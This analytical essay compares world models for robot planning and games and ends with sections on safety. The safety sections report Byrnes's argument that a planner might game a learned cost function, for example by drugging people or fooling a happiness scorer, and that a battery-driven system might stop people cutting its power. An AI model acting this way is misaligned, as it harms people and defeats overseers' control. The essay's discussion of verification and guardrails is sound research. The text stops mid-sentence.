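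Physics-IQ Verified is still a much better test of physics than judging whether a video looks real. The original version, *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), found no relation between a model's visual realism and its physical accuracy. But the test omits two things that matter to a robot. No agent acts during the five seconds, so a model can do well without being able to predict how a different movement would have changed the outcome. Each experiment also has only one correct film, so the test can't show whether a model correctly predicts how likely different outcomes are. A model in which every full glass survives a fast grab may produce convincing videos and still be dangerous to plan with. Odyssey's *Introducing CaliBench* proposes a test of whether simulated outcomes occur with realistic frequencies, and reports that today's best models are far from passing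 it.

Results on WorldMark, another benchmark, show why a model's score should be compared with its competitors' scores. By Odyssey's own assessment, Odyssey-3 came first in three of the four categories, with scores from 76 to 79, but third in the fourth category, where it had its highest score, 80.6.

### Letting an agent act on the predictions

In a closed-loop test, an agent uses the model's predictions to choose an action, observes what happens, and chooses again. Assran and colleagues ran this test on both kinds of world model. They further trained Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, on the same robot recordings and used it in place of V-JEPA 2-AC to plan movements. They knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. The success rates below are from ten trials per task in one laboratory.

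| Task | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Move a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Move a box | 0% | 50% |

Cosmos needed four minutes to plan each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC, the latent model, needed 16 seconds and considered ten times as many possible movements. V-JEPA 2-AC was therefore about 150 times as fast per movement considered. *From Generation to Simulation* understates this difference by describing it as a 15-fold advantage under comparable conditions.

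The comparison shows that a model can generate detailed video and still be almost useless to a planner. It is weaker evidence that latent models are better in principle, because V-JEPA 2's developers ran the test and knew their own model best, and Cosmos might have done better with as many candidates as V-JEPA 2 had. Generators have also become faster, but a planner that had Dreamer 4 generate one frame for each of 8,000 candidates, one after another, would still need more than six minutes per movement. For now, generative models seem better suited to practice in imagination, where the computation happens before the robot has to act.

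Hafner and colleagues measured how realistic Dreamer 4's videos look and how well the model responds to a player's actions. For appearance, they used a standard statistical distance between generated and real videos, where lower is better. Their design changes reduced this distance from 306 to 57 and made the model more than 20 times as fast. To test its responses, they asked a person to carry out 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with five in the large version of Oasis and none in Lucid, two earlier models of the same game. The researchers did not train agents in the versions that looked worse, so the study can't show how much the improvement in appearance contributed to the agent's success.

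After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that nobody had built. This is a plausible continuation of a Minecraft video, since people who place a few blocks often go on to build something, but it is wrong if the player places one block and stops. A viewer may not notice the mistake, whereas an agent that practises in such a world would learn that placing a few blocks is enough to produce a whole structure.

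### How errors grow and how agents find them

How quickly a world model's errors compound depends on what it is predicting. Suppose that every step adds an error of size ε and multiplies the existing error by L. After n steps the total is

error = ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With an error of 1 millimetre per step and 50 steps, the result depends almost entirely on L:

L = 0.9: about 1 centimetre

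L = 1: 5 centimetres

L = 1.1: about 1.2 metres

A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is an example of the first case, because it ends up in the same place whatever its exact path, while a glass rocking on the edge of a table is an example of the last. How many seconds ahead a world model can predict therefore depends on what it is predicting.

The model's own mistakes also cause problems. After a few steps, its input consists of generated frames, with small flaws that a model trained only on real frames hasn't been trained to handle. Developers try to prepare the model for these flaws. V-JEPA 2-AC also trains on two-step predictions, using its first output as its second input. Dreamer 4 trains with noise added to past frames, and its developers found that having the network predict clean frames directly prevented subtle errors from building up. Taking a new camera image after every movement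 helps even more, but that isn't possible when a policy trains entirely inside the world model.

Long plans are also harder to search. With 20 possible movements per step, there are about 10¹³ sequences of ten steps, so a planner can examine only a tiny fraction of them.

If a world model's estimate of every plan's value is within ε of the truth, the plan it rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the best plan, because the model can overrate the chosen plan by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, prove a more elaborate result that links the training error of a JEPA model to the quality of its plans.

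The simple guarantee requires the model's errors to be small for every action, but training makes them small only on average, for the actions in the recordings. A planner also considers other actions, and it tends to choose ones that the model scores too highly. If 800 movements are equally good and the model's errors about them are independent, the movement with the best score will look better than it is by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error. Similar movements tend to have similar errors, so the real exaggeration is smaller, but a more thorough search makes it worse. The same arithmetic makes the best of eight videos score higher than the average one. In that case the benchmark's selector can find the best video, but the planner may choose a movement only because the model's error makes it look good.

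Reinforcement learning inside a model strengthens this effect because the policy returns to the same mistake thousands of times, as the Doom agent did with the fireballs. TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* raises a similar concern about agents trained in Genie 4.

The usual defence is to keep the agent close to situations covered by the model's training data. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of the arm to about 13 centimetres because the recordings contained few larger ones. Hafner and colleagues penalised Dreamer 4's policy for departing from the behaviour of human players. Half of their training examples were recordings in which the player completed a task, and a world model trained on these would have learned that attempts usually succeed. They therefore used that half to train the policy and trained the world model's predictions only on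 an unselected sample. A robot lab that keeps only its successful demonstrations would introduce the same bias into its model.

Such limits keep an agent close to human behaviour, so it is unlikely to discover a much better way of doing the task. The alternative is to find the model's mistakes and correct them. Odyssey's *World Model* describes PROWL, in which an agent explores games as an adversary of the world model to improve it. A lab can also check whether the policy is exploiting the model's errors by testing it on the real robot at intervals during training. If its success rate keeps rising in the model but has stopped rising on the robot, the policy is probably learning those errors, and further training in the model may do more harm than good.

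## Comparing systems with and without purpose-built world models on the same tasks

A world model that predicts well can still be a bad investment if a system without one does the same work at no greater cost. The most direct test is to disable the world model and measure the change in performance. Ha and Schmidhuber did this with their car-racing agent, which scored far lower without its memory component. Developers of large robot systems rarely publish such tests, so most of the evidence comes from comparing systems that also differ in other ways.

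### What a fair comparison holds equal

If a lab has trained two policies for its table-clearing robot, and only one includes a predictor, it should test both with the same plates in the same starting positions, and with the same instructions, sensors and time limits. It should also have trained both on the same robot recordings, using about the same computing power. Pretraining is harder to match. If one policy began as a video generator and the other as a language model, that difference is what the lab wants to test, so it can only compare policies of similar size and training compute.

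The lab should record response time and cost as well as success rates. A robot that needs 20 seconds to choose a movement can't catch a falling plate, and a restaurant won't pay $30 to have one plate cleared. Cost per success is more informative than cost per action, because a policy with cheap actions may need many more of them. The lab should also repeat the test on real hardware, since parts don't wear out in a simulation and the simulation can pause while the policy computes.

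Small tests can mislead too. At a success rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points after 20 trials and 3 points after 1,200. The 3-point margin applies only to the tasks in the test. If the 1,200 trials are ten repeats of each of 120 tasks, the success rate on other tasks is less certain, because a policy that can't stack blocks is likely to fail all ten repeats of a block-stacking task.

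### Policies that predict the future and policies that don't

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) usually starts from a model trained on images and text. Developers add a component that outputs movements and train the combined model on recorded demonstrations. The policy then maps camera images and an instruction directly to a short series of movements. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is a widely used example. A VLA is model-free, although its pretraining may have given it an implicit world model.

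A world-action model, or WAM, usually starts from a video generator and predicts future camera images and movements together. It learns the joint probability that Zhu uses to connect policies with world models. The chain rule also allows another way of splitting that probability:

p(next observation, action | history, goal) = p(next observation | history, goal) × p(action | history, next observation, goal)

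On this reading, the model predicts how the scene will look if the task goes well, for example with the gripper around the stem of the glass, and then infers the movement that would produce that change, a step called inverse dynamics. This split lets a developer train the scene predictor on videos of people clearing tables, which contain no robot movements. Other WAMs generate the images and the movements at the same time. Either way, a WAM can act on a single predicted future, whereas V-JEPA 2's planner compares hundreds of possible movements.

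According to Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs*, a model trained on images and text learns to describe a scene but not to predict what happens to a mug when the gripper closes. Robot demonstrations then have to teach it the physics as well as the task. A WAM has already learned some physics from video, so it should adapt to new robots with fewer demonstrations. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this efficiency claim because it develops the Cosmos world models and sells the chips that run them.

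### GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab-120

*RoboLab*, by Yang, Dagli and colleagues, presents a simulation benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks, such as putting an onion in a wooden bowl or stacking four blocks in a given order. A typical task has two steps and nine objects. The benchmark is meant for policies trained on real-world recordings, so the simulated scenes are unfamiliar to them. NVIDIA reports that policies rank similarly on RoboLab and on RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots.

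The tasks test language as well as movement. In one example, with the same scene and goal each time, π0.5 took 8.9 seconds to carry out "Take all the bananas out of the bin" and 20.1 seconds for "Take the bananas out", but never completed "Empty the grey bin". A general-purpose model has an obvious advantage with such instructions.

In *Astranomy* (October 2026), Yang, Khetan and Zhang of Nvidia Research had GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot without further training on robot data. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports success rates of 66.3 per cent when Astra generated actions directly and 74.8 per cent when it worked in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the researchers' own tests, the specialised policies Cosmos3-Nano-Policy (a WAM) and π0.5 had success rates of 36.8 per cent and 28.0 per cent respectively.

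Press accounts compare Astra with a specialised policy that scored 51 per cent. That figure comes from Nvidia's leaderboard, not from the same set of tests, and it matches an entry called Lakeside. The leaderboard lists Lakeside's type as "LWM" without defining it. The abbreviation probably stands for "latent world model" or "large world model", which would mean that Astra beat a system with a purpose-built world model. Whatever the abbreviation means, Astra also beat every entry that the leaderboard classes as a WAM.

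| Specialised policy | Type on the leaderboard | Parameters | Success, all tasks | Success, complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeside | LWM | 5 billion | 51.0% | 42.4% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | WAM | 27.3 billion | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | WAM | 16 billion | 36.8% | 25.3% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| DreamZero | WAM | 14 billion | 25.7% | 14.1% |
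| Cosmos3-Edge-Policy | WAM | 4 billion | 22.9% | 11.8% |

These results refute the construction claim for such simulated tabletop tasks, at the level of performance that systems with world models have reached so far. They don't show that world models are useless for these tasks. Astra differs from the specialised policies in training data, computing power and response time, so nobody can attribute its lead to the absence of a predictor. On another benchmark, *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) found that Astra succeeded in 92.1 per cent of trials, while the best learned policy on the leaderboard succeeded in 60.8 per cent, or 75.5 per cent with nine times as much training data. It likewise warns that such gaps "measure systems rather than any single design choice".

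The test set-up also has a large effect. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 57.1 per cent of RoboLab trials at the standard step limit and 69.2 per cent with up to ten times as many steps. Including the two versions in *Astranomy*, Astra has four scores between 57 and 75 per cent. π0.5 scored 28.0 per cent on the leaderboard but 37.9 per cent in *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026). These differences of 18 and 10 points between tests of the same model are larger than many of the gaps between policies in the table.

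The systems being compared can also have different sensors. The leaderboard's top entry, AMP1, is a language-model agent with a success rate of 86.0 per cent, but it apparently receives depth measurements, which most of the specialised policies don't. Nvidia has paused new submissions while it revises the process.

Astra's success was also expensive. According to unwire.hk, the Codex version used 30.9 million tokens and about $36.40 for each successful task, compared with $1.96 for the direct version. If those figures include the cost of failed attempts, an average attempt cost about $27 with Codex and $1.30 without. On that assumption, the extra $26 raised the chance of success by 8.5 percentage points, or about $300 for each additional success. The direct version took 18.56 seconds per response on average, which is too slow to react to a plate slipping off a table, since the plate reaches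 the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and π0.5 both respond within milliseconds, so speed is a reason to use a small specialised policy, but not to give it a world model.

### World-action models against vision-language-action policies

Comparing WAMs with VLAs tests the efficiency claim more directly, since both are specialised policies that learn from demonstrations. The leading entries of each kind in the table, BiMind v0.5 and Praxis-1, scored almost the same overall. BiMind v0.5 was 3 points ahead over all the tasks, which could be chance, and 8 points behind on the complex ones. There are only 17 complex tasks, so a few that happen to suit one policy could account for the 8-point gap.

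Size probably explains part of the results lower down. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, with almost five times as many parameters as π0.5, beat it by 9 points. Cosmos3-Edge-Policy, a WAM nearly as small as π0.5, scored 5 points below it. Training data also differ. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* attributes π0.5's lead over its own model to a huge and varied private dataset.

*ARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues, 2026) controlled for some of this by giving both kinds of policy the same extra training data. The researchers had a vision-language model annotate about 75,000 robot-arm demonstrations from DROID, a public dataset. Each annotation described what was true in the scene, what the robot should do next, what effect this should have, and what it should avoid. The researchers then trained π0.5 and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy further on the annotated demonstrations.

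Both π0.5 and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy improved substantially after adaptation. On RoboLab-120, with the most specifically worded instructions, the adapted π0.5 succeeded in 45.0 per cent of trials and the adapted Cosmos3-Nano-Policy in 51.2 per cent. On another benchmark, MolmoSpaces, π0.5 gained 27.2 percentage points and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy 18.6. On 50 tasks that require more reasoning, π0.5 gained 46.8 points and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy 50.0.

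The WAM, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, kept a 6-point lead on RoboLab-120, but some of that lead may come from interpreting the notes better rather than from video prediction. At first the notes had little effect on π0.5's actions, so the researchers had to add some deliberately false ones and penalise it for acting as before. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy didn't need this, and they point out that its language component has 8 billion parameters to π0.5's 2 billion.

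The notes also mean that the adapted π0.5 is no longer a clear example of a policy without a predictor, because a note that closing the gripper should lift the mug is a prediction of what an action will do. This is encouraging for a lab, which can apparently get part of the benefit of prediction by adding sentences to its existing recordings, without training a model to generate video.

Other comparisons differ on which kind of policy is better. *LADDER* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded in 19.6 per cent of trials on a set of longer tasks and Cosmos-3 in 11.1 per cent, although Cosmos scored higher on RoboLab-120's complex tasks. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robot company Galbot, found practically no difference. In 50 trials on ten RoboLab tasks, π0.5 and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy each succeeded 18 times and DreamZero 17 times.

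A lab can also train a policy in an ordinary, hand-coded physics simulator. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose success rate on RoboLab's simple tasks rose from 5.2 to 44.6 per cent with this kind of training. Its overall success rate was 37.3 per cent, about the same as Cosmos3-Nano-Policy's 36.8, but on complex tasks its rate was only 13.2 per cent, compared with 25.3 for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. Predicting video may therefore help more on complex tasks. The leaderboard also hints at this, but *LADDER*'s results suggest the opposite.

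The efficiency claim for robot policies remains unproven. If WAMs do have an advantage, much of it may come from pretraining, since Fast-WAM does well without generating future frames when it acts. A lab could learn more by training the same network twice on the same recordings, with and without the video-prediction part of the objective, and plotting success rate against the number of demonstrations. The plot would show how many fewer demonstrations, if any, the network needs with video prediction to reach the same success rate.

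### Dishes, bottles and the clock

General-purpose models do less well at precise handling than at tasks that require knowledge. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined Astra's brief first place on RoboDojo, a simulation benchmark of 42 tasks. Astra excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements, which the best specialised policies handled better. Another model might have come first if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks.

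GPT-6-Astra succeeds far more often when it has more time. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that, after studying ten demonstrations of each task, Astra succeeded in 15 per cent of RoboDojo's precision trials within the official step limit. With up to ten times as many steps, it succeeded in 87.5 per cent, because it could notice a failed attempt and try again. The average time rose from 35 minutes to more than three hours. On real robots, such long attempts are impractical because of safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to react to events as they happen.

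*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports a recent test that used dishes, one of LeCun's favourite examples. The testing company Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts at ten kinds of task. But in 90 dishwasher trials, the nine models together placed only five dishes in the rack, and none of them put any laundry in the washing machine. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

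Brown could cite the 61 successes, and LeCun could cite the dishes. But Artificial Analysis didn't test a WAM on the same tasks, so the failures don't show that a world model would have helped. The main difficulty was grasping, and better control software or hands might solve it. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra directed real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the same model, new control software raised its success from 5 out of 10 attempts to all 10, cut the median time from 16.6 to 4 minutes, and reduced the average cost per attempt from $164.34 to $12.72.

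Specialised policies may still be cheaper. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) lists Dream-1, a WAM that can operate unfamiliar two-armed robots, from $3 an hour. At that price, the $36.40 that Astra spent on one successful task with Codex would pay for about 12 hours of Dream-1. The hourly price doesn't show how many tasks Dream-1 would complete in that time, and a cheap VLA would have a similar advantage.

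A lab can also combine the two approaches. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that having Astra review and correct π0.5's proposed movements worked much better than using Astra alone, though frequent reviews were costly. This arrangement has no purpose-built world model. OpenAI considered Astra's results good enough to disband its separate robotics team, but nobody has shown that such a model can handle fragile objects quickly and reliably. The construction claim therefore remains unsettled for that kind of work.

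### Games

In games, researchers can give every system the same rules and scoring, and let it play millions of times. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, is the best-known success of planning with a learned model. One part of its network turns the current position into a latent representation. Another takes that representation and a possible move, and predicts the next representation and any reward. A third estimates how good the position is and which moves look promising. MuZero uses these predictions to search through many sequences of moves before choosing its next move. It is trained to predict only what helps it choose well, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board or screen.

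MuZero, which searches with a learned world model rather than the game's rules, matched the strongest earlier programs at chess, shogi and Go and set records on a standard suite of 57 Atari video games. But top play at Dota 2 and Atari does not require a purpose-built world model. In 2019 OpenAI Five, trained by reinforcement learning without one, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, also model-free, became the first program to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, including some at which MuZero had failed completely.

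The evidence for the efficiency claim is stronger. On the Atari games, MuZero's median score was slightly higher than that of R2D2, the leading model-free agent at the time, after about half as many frames of play. But searching ahead requires extra computation for every move, so MuZero didn't necessarily use less computation overall. After training, MuZero played many Atari games well with almost no search. Planning had helped to train a policy that could then act mostly without it, as in the design that LeCun proposed in 2022.

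Go provides stronger evidence for planning. The best programs play far better when they search ahead than when they play the move their network ranks highest. But this doesn't require a learned world model, because a program given the rules can calculate the next position exactly. A learned model becomes useful when nobody can write down the rules, as with the behavior of a wet plate.

General-purpose models now handle unfamiliar games too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on game-like puzzles with a standard set-up that let it keep notes, and 99.9 per cent with one that also preserved its earlier reasoning. On 96 per cent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human. Astra worked out each game's rules and wrote them down in its own shorthand, which ARC Prize describes as a compact symbolic world model. This suggests that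 a world model may be very useful in a new game, and that a general-purpose model can make one as it plays. This evidence supports the containment claim and counts against the construction claim.

### Driving

A self-driving car must handle events that are too rare or dangerous to practise on the road. If something happens once in 100 million miles, a fleet that drives 10 million miles a month will encounter it about once a year. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which is built on Google's Genie 3 and simulates such events on demand. It generates both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the car's own actions, and see how the driving system responds to a tornado or an elephant in the road.

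Engineers can also stage rare events on a closed track, build them in a conventional simulator, or alter recordings of real drives. A generative model probably lets them produce more variety with less work, which would support the efficiency claim. But Waymo's announcement showed examples of generated scenes, not a comparison of the car's safety with and without them. Waymo could make that comparison by training or testing two versions of its driver with the same budget, one with generated scenes and one with conventional simulation, and seeing which did better in real situations new to both.

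Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, more than five years before it announced the Waymo World Model. So driverless cars don't require a world model that generates whole scenes, which refutes the construction claim for that kind of model. However, Waymo's cars have long planned around predictions from networks trained to forecast where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. These networks are a narrow kind of purpose-built world model, so driving doesn't refute the construction claim for models that predict only the few things a planner uses.

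## Working out what depends on success

Waymo's driverless cars carried passengers for more than five years before the company announced a world model that generates whole scenes. The cars ran without such a model, but Waymo evidently thinks one is worth having. A lab considering a similar investment faces four possible outcomes, depending on whether its goal requires a purpose-built world model and whether anyone can build one that works well enough in the time available.

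| | Someone builds one that works | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| The goal requires one | The lab that invested can reach the goal first. The lab that didn't must buy access or catch up. | Neither lab reaches the goal. The lab that invested has lost its money but knows more about why the goal is hard. |
| The goal doesn't require one | Both labs can reach the goal. The investment pays if the model cuts costs or opens a new market. | The lab that invested has less to show for its money. The lab that didn't has kept its money for its main bet. |

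For mathematics, theoretical physics and much software work, results from general-purpose models have already ruled out the top row. For a robot that handles fragile dishes quickly, all four outcomes are still possible.

Even if the goal requires a world model and someone builds one, a lab that didn't invest will probably be late rather than shut out. PAN 2's weights and code are public, and Google sells access to Genie 4. If the lab needs two years to catch up, it loses two years of sales and any customers who won't switch, which is much less than the value of the whole market. If a lab does invest and the project fails, it can still use the recordings it made for the world model to train a policy.

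### Paying its way without being necessary

Suppose a robot lab compares eight policies by running 100 real trials of each. If a trial takes three minutes, the comparison takes 40 hours, and at $100 an hour for the robot and its operator it costs $4,000. RoboWorld needed about 100 chip-hours to compare eight policies, which would cost $300 at $3 an hour. Simulation saves $3,700 per comparison, so a simulator that costs $1 million to build pays for itself after about 270 comparisons. A lab that makes one comparison a day recovers that cost in nine months, while a lab that makes one a week needs five years. The second lab should probably rent a simulator or adapt a public one.

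A world model can also be sold as a product. ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) describes Overworld, a start-up that builds video game worlds, such as a spooky forest that changes as a character moves through it. Players want a world that responds to them, but they don't need it to simulate the friction of a wet plate accurately. A model that is useless for training robots could therefore sell well as a game.

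LeCun sees another market in science. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he suggests that a researcher could specify a property, such as how well a compound separates hydrogen from oxygen, and have a program search a predictive model for ways to achieve it. He expects similar uses in treating patients and controlling factories. But he also says the models that work well for proteins are specialised, so success with one of these uses may contribute little to the others.

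### General-purpose robots

Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that world models are most useful as a faster and cheaper path to AI for robots. This is the efficiency claim, and it suggests that a lab should count how much a world model changes its chances of building that AI, not the full value of robots.

Suppose a good table-clearing robot would earn $100 million a year. The lab thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of controlling the robot well enough with general-purpose models and ordinary policies, and a 75 per cent chance if it also has a world model. The world model is then worth 15 per cent of $100 million, or $15 million a year. If there is an even chance that anyone will make a hand that can grip wet plates, its value falls to $7.5 million.

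The probabilities in this example are invented, and nobody has good estimates of them. GPT-6 Astra's results in simulation are a reason to raise the first probability, though not by much, because the model responds slowly and has trouble with dishes. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is looking for customers in manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics, but in March 2026 The News reported no definite date for its first world model.

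### Practice when human data runs short

Developers have already used much of the text that people have written. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that there is "some truth" in worries about data running out, but that developers can still get more from the data and designs they have. One possible way is to let agents practise in generated environments, where they can attempt millions of tasks that no human has recorded.

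Such practice can turn knowledge into skill. Dreamer 4's agent needed no new recordings of the game to improve on the policy it had cloned from human players. But a robot practicing in a generated kitchen can't learn facts about plates that were missing from the world model's training data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, also warns that planners trained on a world model's output can inherit its faults.

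The value of generated environments also depends on what the agent is practising. An agent learning to program can practise on real programs, which are easy to copy and have no modelling error. A robot practising in a real kitchen can break things, and the kitchen can't be copied. Success in generating environments therefore matters most for physical work, where accurate environments are also hardest to generate.

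### Learning from less data

LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours. By then, the teenager has been awake for about 100,000 hours and has spent much of that time learning how objects move. V-JEPA 2 likewise learned mostly from internet video before a short final stage of training on robot recordings. That stage matters most to a robot lab because the lab has to pay for those recordings itself. If a world model cut the demonstrations needed for a new task from 200 hours to 20, the lab could afford to teach its robot many more tasks.

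The kind of data may matter as much as the amount. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a proof by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero about LeJEPA, a newer version of LeCun's latent design. The proof shows that LeJEPA's summaries recover the true variables behind an image, such as an object's position and speed, under certain conditions. Two of these are that the variables follow a bell curve and that the data cover the possible situations roughly evenly.

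In a test of this on a simulated arm with two joints, the fit between the recovered and true joint angles was about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, when the arm had explored its positions evenly. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, the fit never exceeded 0.5. A toy arm is limited evidence about real robots, but the result suggests that a company hoping to train a world model on the logs of working robots may have to pay for varied movements that do no useful work.

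### Demand for chips

World models could increase the demand for chips, but probably by much less than general-purpose models. Dreamer 4 needs one H100 chip to generate a game for one player. If a million people each used such a model for an hour a day, spread evenly over the day, they would need about 42,000 chips, which would cost about $1.3 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) puts Alphabet's 2026 spending on AI infrastructure and other initiatives at about $205 billion.

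More detailed worlds would need more chips, while a latent model that saved a robot lab some training could reduce the lab's demand for them. A company that sells chips benefits whether its customers build world models or large general-purpose models, but for most labs chips are part of the cost of the bet.

### When human-level AI might arrive

Hassabis has shortened his forecast for human-level AI several times. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as saying five to ten years in January 2026 and "2030 plus or minus a year" a few months later. In October he said two to three years, which Tom's Guide interprets as 2028 or 2029. By then he no longer ran Google DeepMind day to day. He had become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist in August, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

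His definition of AGI may have changed along with his forecast date. In January he included the physical skill of elite athletes. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gives his October definition as the full range of human cognitive abilities. It also describes his proposed test, in which a system trained only on knowledge from before 1912 would have to derive general relativity. A system could pass that test without any physical skill. If the October forecast leaves out physical skill, some of the apparent acceleration comes from an easier target. However, these are short press summaries, and Exame gives different dates for the same test. In May, 鉅亨網's *2030年AGI倒數計時* still listed understanding of the physical world among the things he thought needed a breakthrough.

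The difference matters for a lab's plans. If human-level AI includes robots and requires world models, a forecast of two to three years is a reason to hurry, because a five-year project would finish too late. If the forecast covers only work done at a computer, AI may reach that level without a purpose-built world model and could then help build one, which is a reason to wait. LeCun expects neither kind of human-level AI that soon. He told Manyika that human-level AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that a published idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry.

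### Checking a plan before acting

A policy that maps camera images directly to movements gives nobody a plan to check. LeCun argues that a system with a world model can be safe by design, because it predicts the results of a plan before carrying it out. In his design, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

total cost = task cost(final state) + sum of guardrail costs(every predicted state)

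The task objective measures how far the robot is from its goal, such as a cleared table. The guardrail objectives penalise danger along the whole predicted path, so a plan that swings a knife past a child's face scores badly even if the table ends up clear. LeCun wants the guardrails to be immutable. The planner can allow for uncertainty by using the worst predicted outcome instead of the average.

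This is an advantage if the predictions are accurate and the costs describe what people care about. Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the costs are harder to get right. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests building in drives such as curiosity and pleasure at human joy, but doesn't explain how to write them as code. Suppose developers train a network to score how happy the people in a video look. A capable planner would search for anything that gets a high score, which might include drugging people or making videos that the network scores wrongly. Byrnes adds that a system with a drive to avoid "hunger", meaning a low battery, has a reason to stop people from cutting off its power.

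Better prediction makes these problems worse, because a planner with a more accurate world model is better at exploiting a badly written cost function and at pursuing harmful goals that someone gives it on purpose. A person who controls the software can delete the guardrails and keep the rest of the system.

Whether anyone can inspect the model depends on its design. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that explicit planning would make an agent much easier to interpret if researchers can understand the world model's hidden states. In a latent model, those states are lists of numbers. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that information about a hazard may be lost when the model compresses its input into these lists. A generative model produces pictures that anyone can look at, but a realistic picture can hide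 a physical error.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a world model as part of a separate check on an AI system. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and the world model describes what the system's outputs would do. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to that model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can be of any type, so a lab whose main bet is on general-purpose models could use this method without changing how it trains them.

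But the method needs a different kind of world model from the ones most developers are building. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from level 0, no world model, to level 5, where the proof holds in every possible world and so needs no model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, which is a fair description of Genie 4 or V-JEPA 2. Level 3 is a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Money spent on a video generator does little to bring level 3 or 4 models closer.

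A proof is also only as good as the model behind it. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most e at each step, and a proof covers n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues give the probability that the system really stays safe as at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun used this formula to argue against language models. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of safety. Guaranteeing a 99 per cent chance requires an error rate of about one in 100,000.

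Critics object that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the system might have such a model even if its overseers don't.

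Richens and colleagues suggest a way around this. Their theorem shows how to extract a world model from any sufficiently capable agent. But it guarantees little about rare events such as accidents, so the extracted model could be least reliable in the cases that matter most for a safety check. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods can't give strong mathematical assurances about the most advanced AI systems, but that research on these methods should continue.

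### When the model is wrong

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, apart from some trivial cases, any world model that differs from reality will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. Such a pair exists in any set of policies that includes all the small variations on at least one of its members, even if every policy in the set is nearly optimal. A lab that uses the model to choose the safer of two robots may therefore choose the more dangerous one.

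Many such mistakes will be too small to matter. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without a serious one. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any event after a single action, and let ε be the largest ranking mistake that the lab can accept, measured in total reward. The safe horizon, in steps, is

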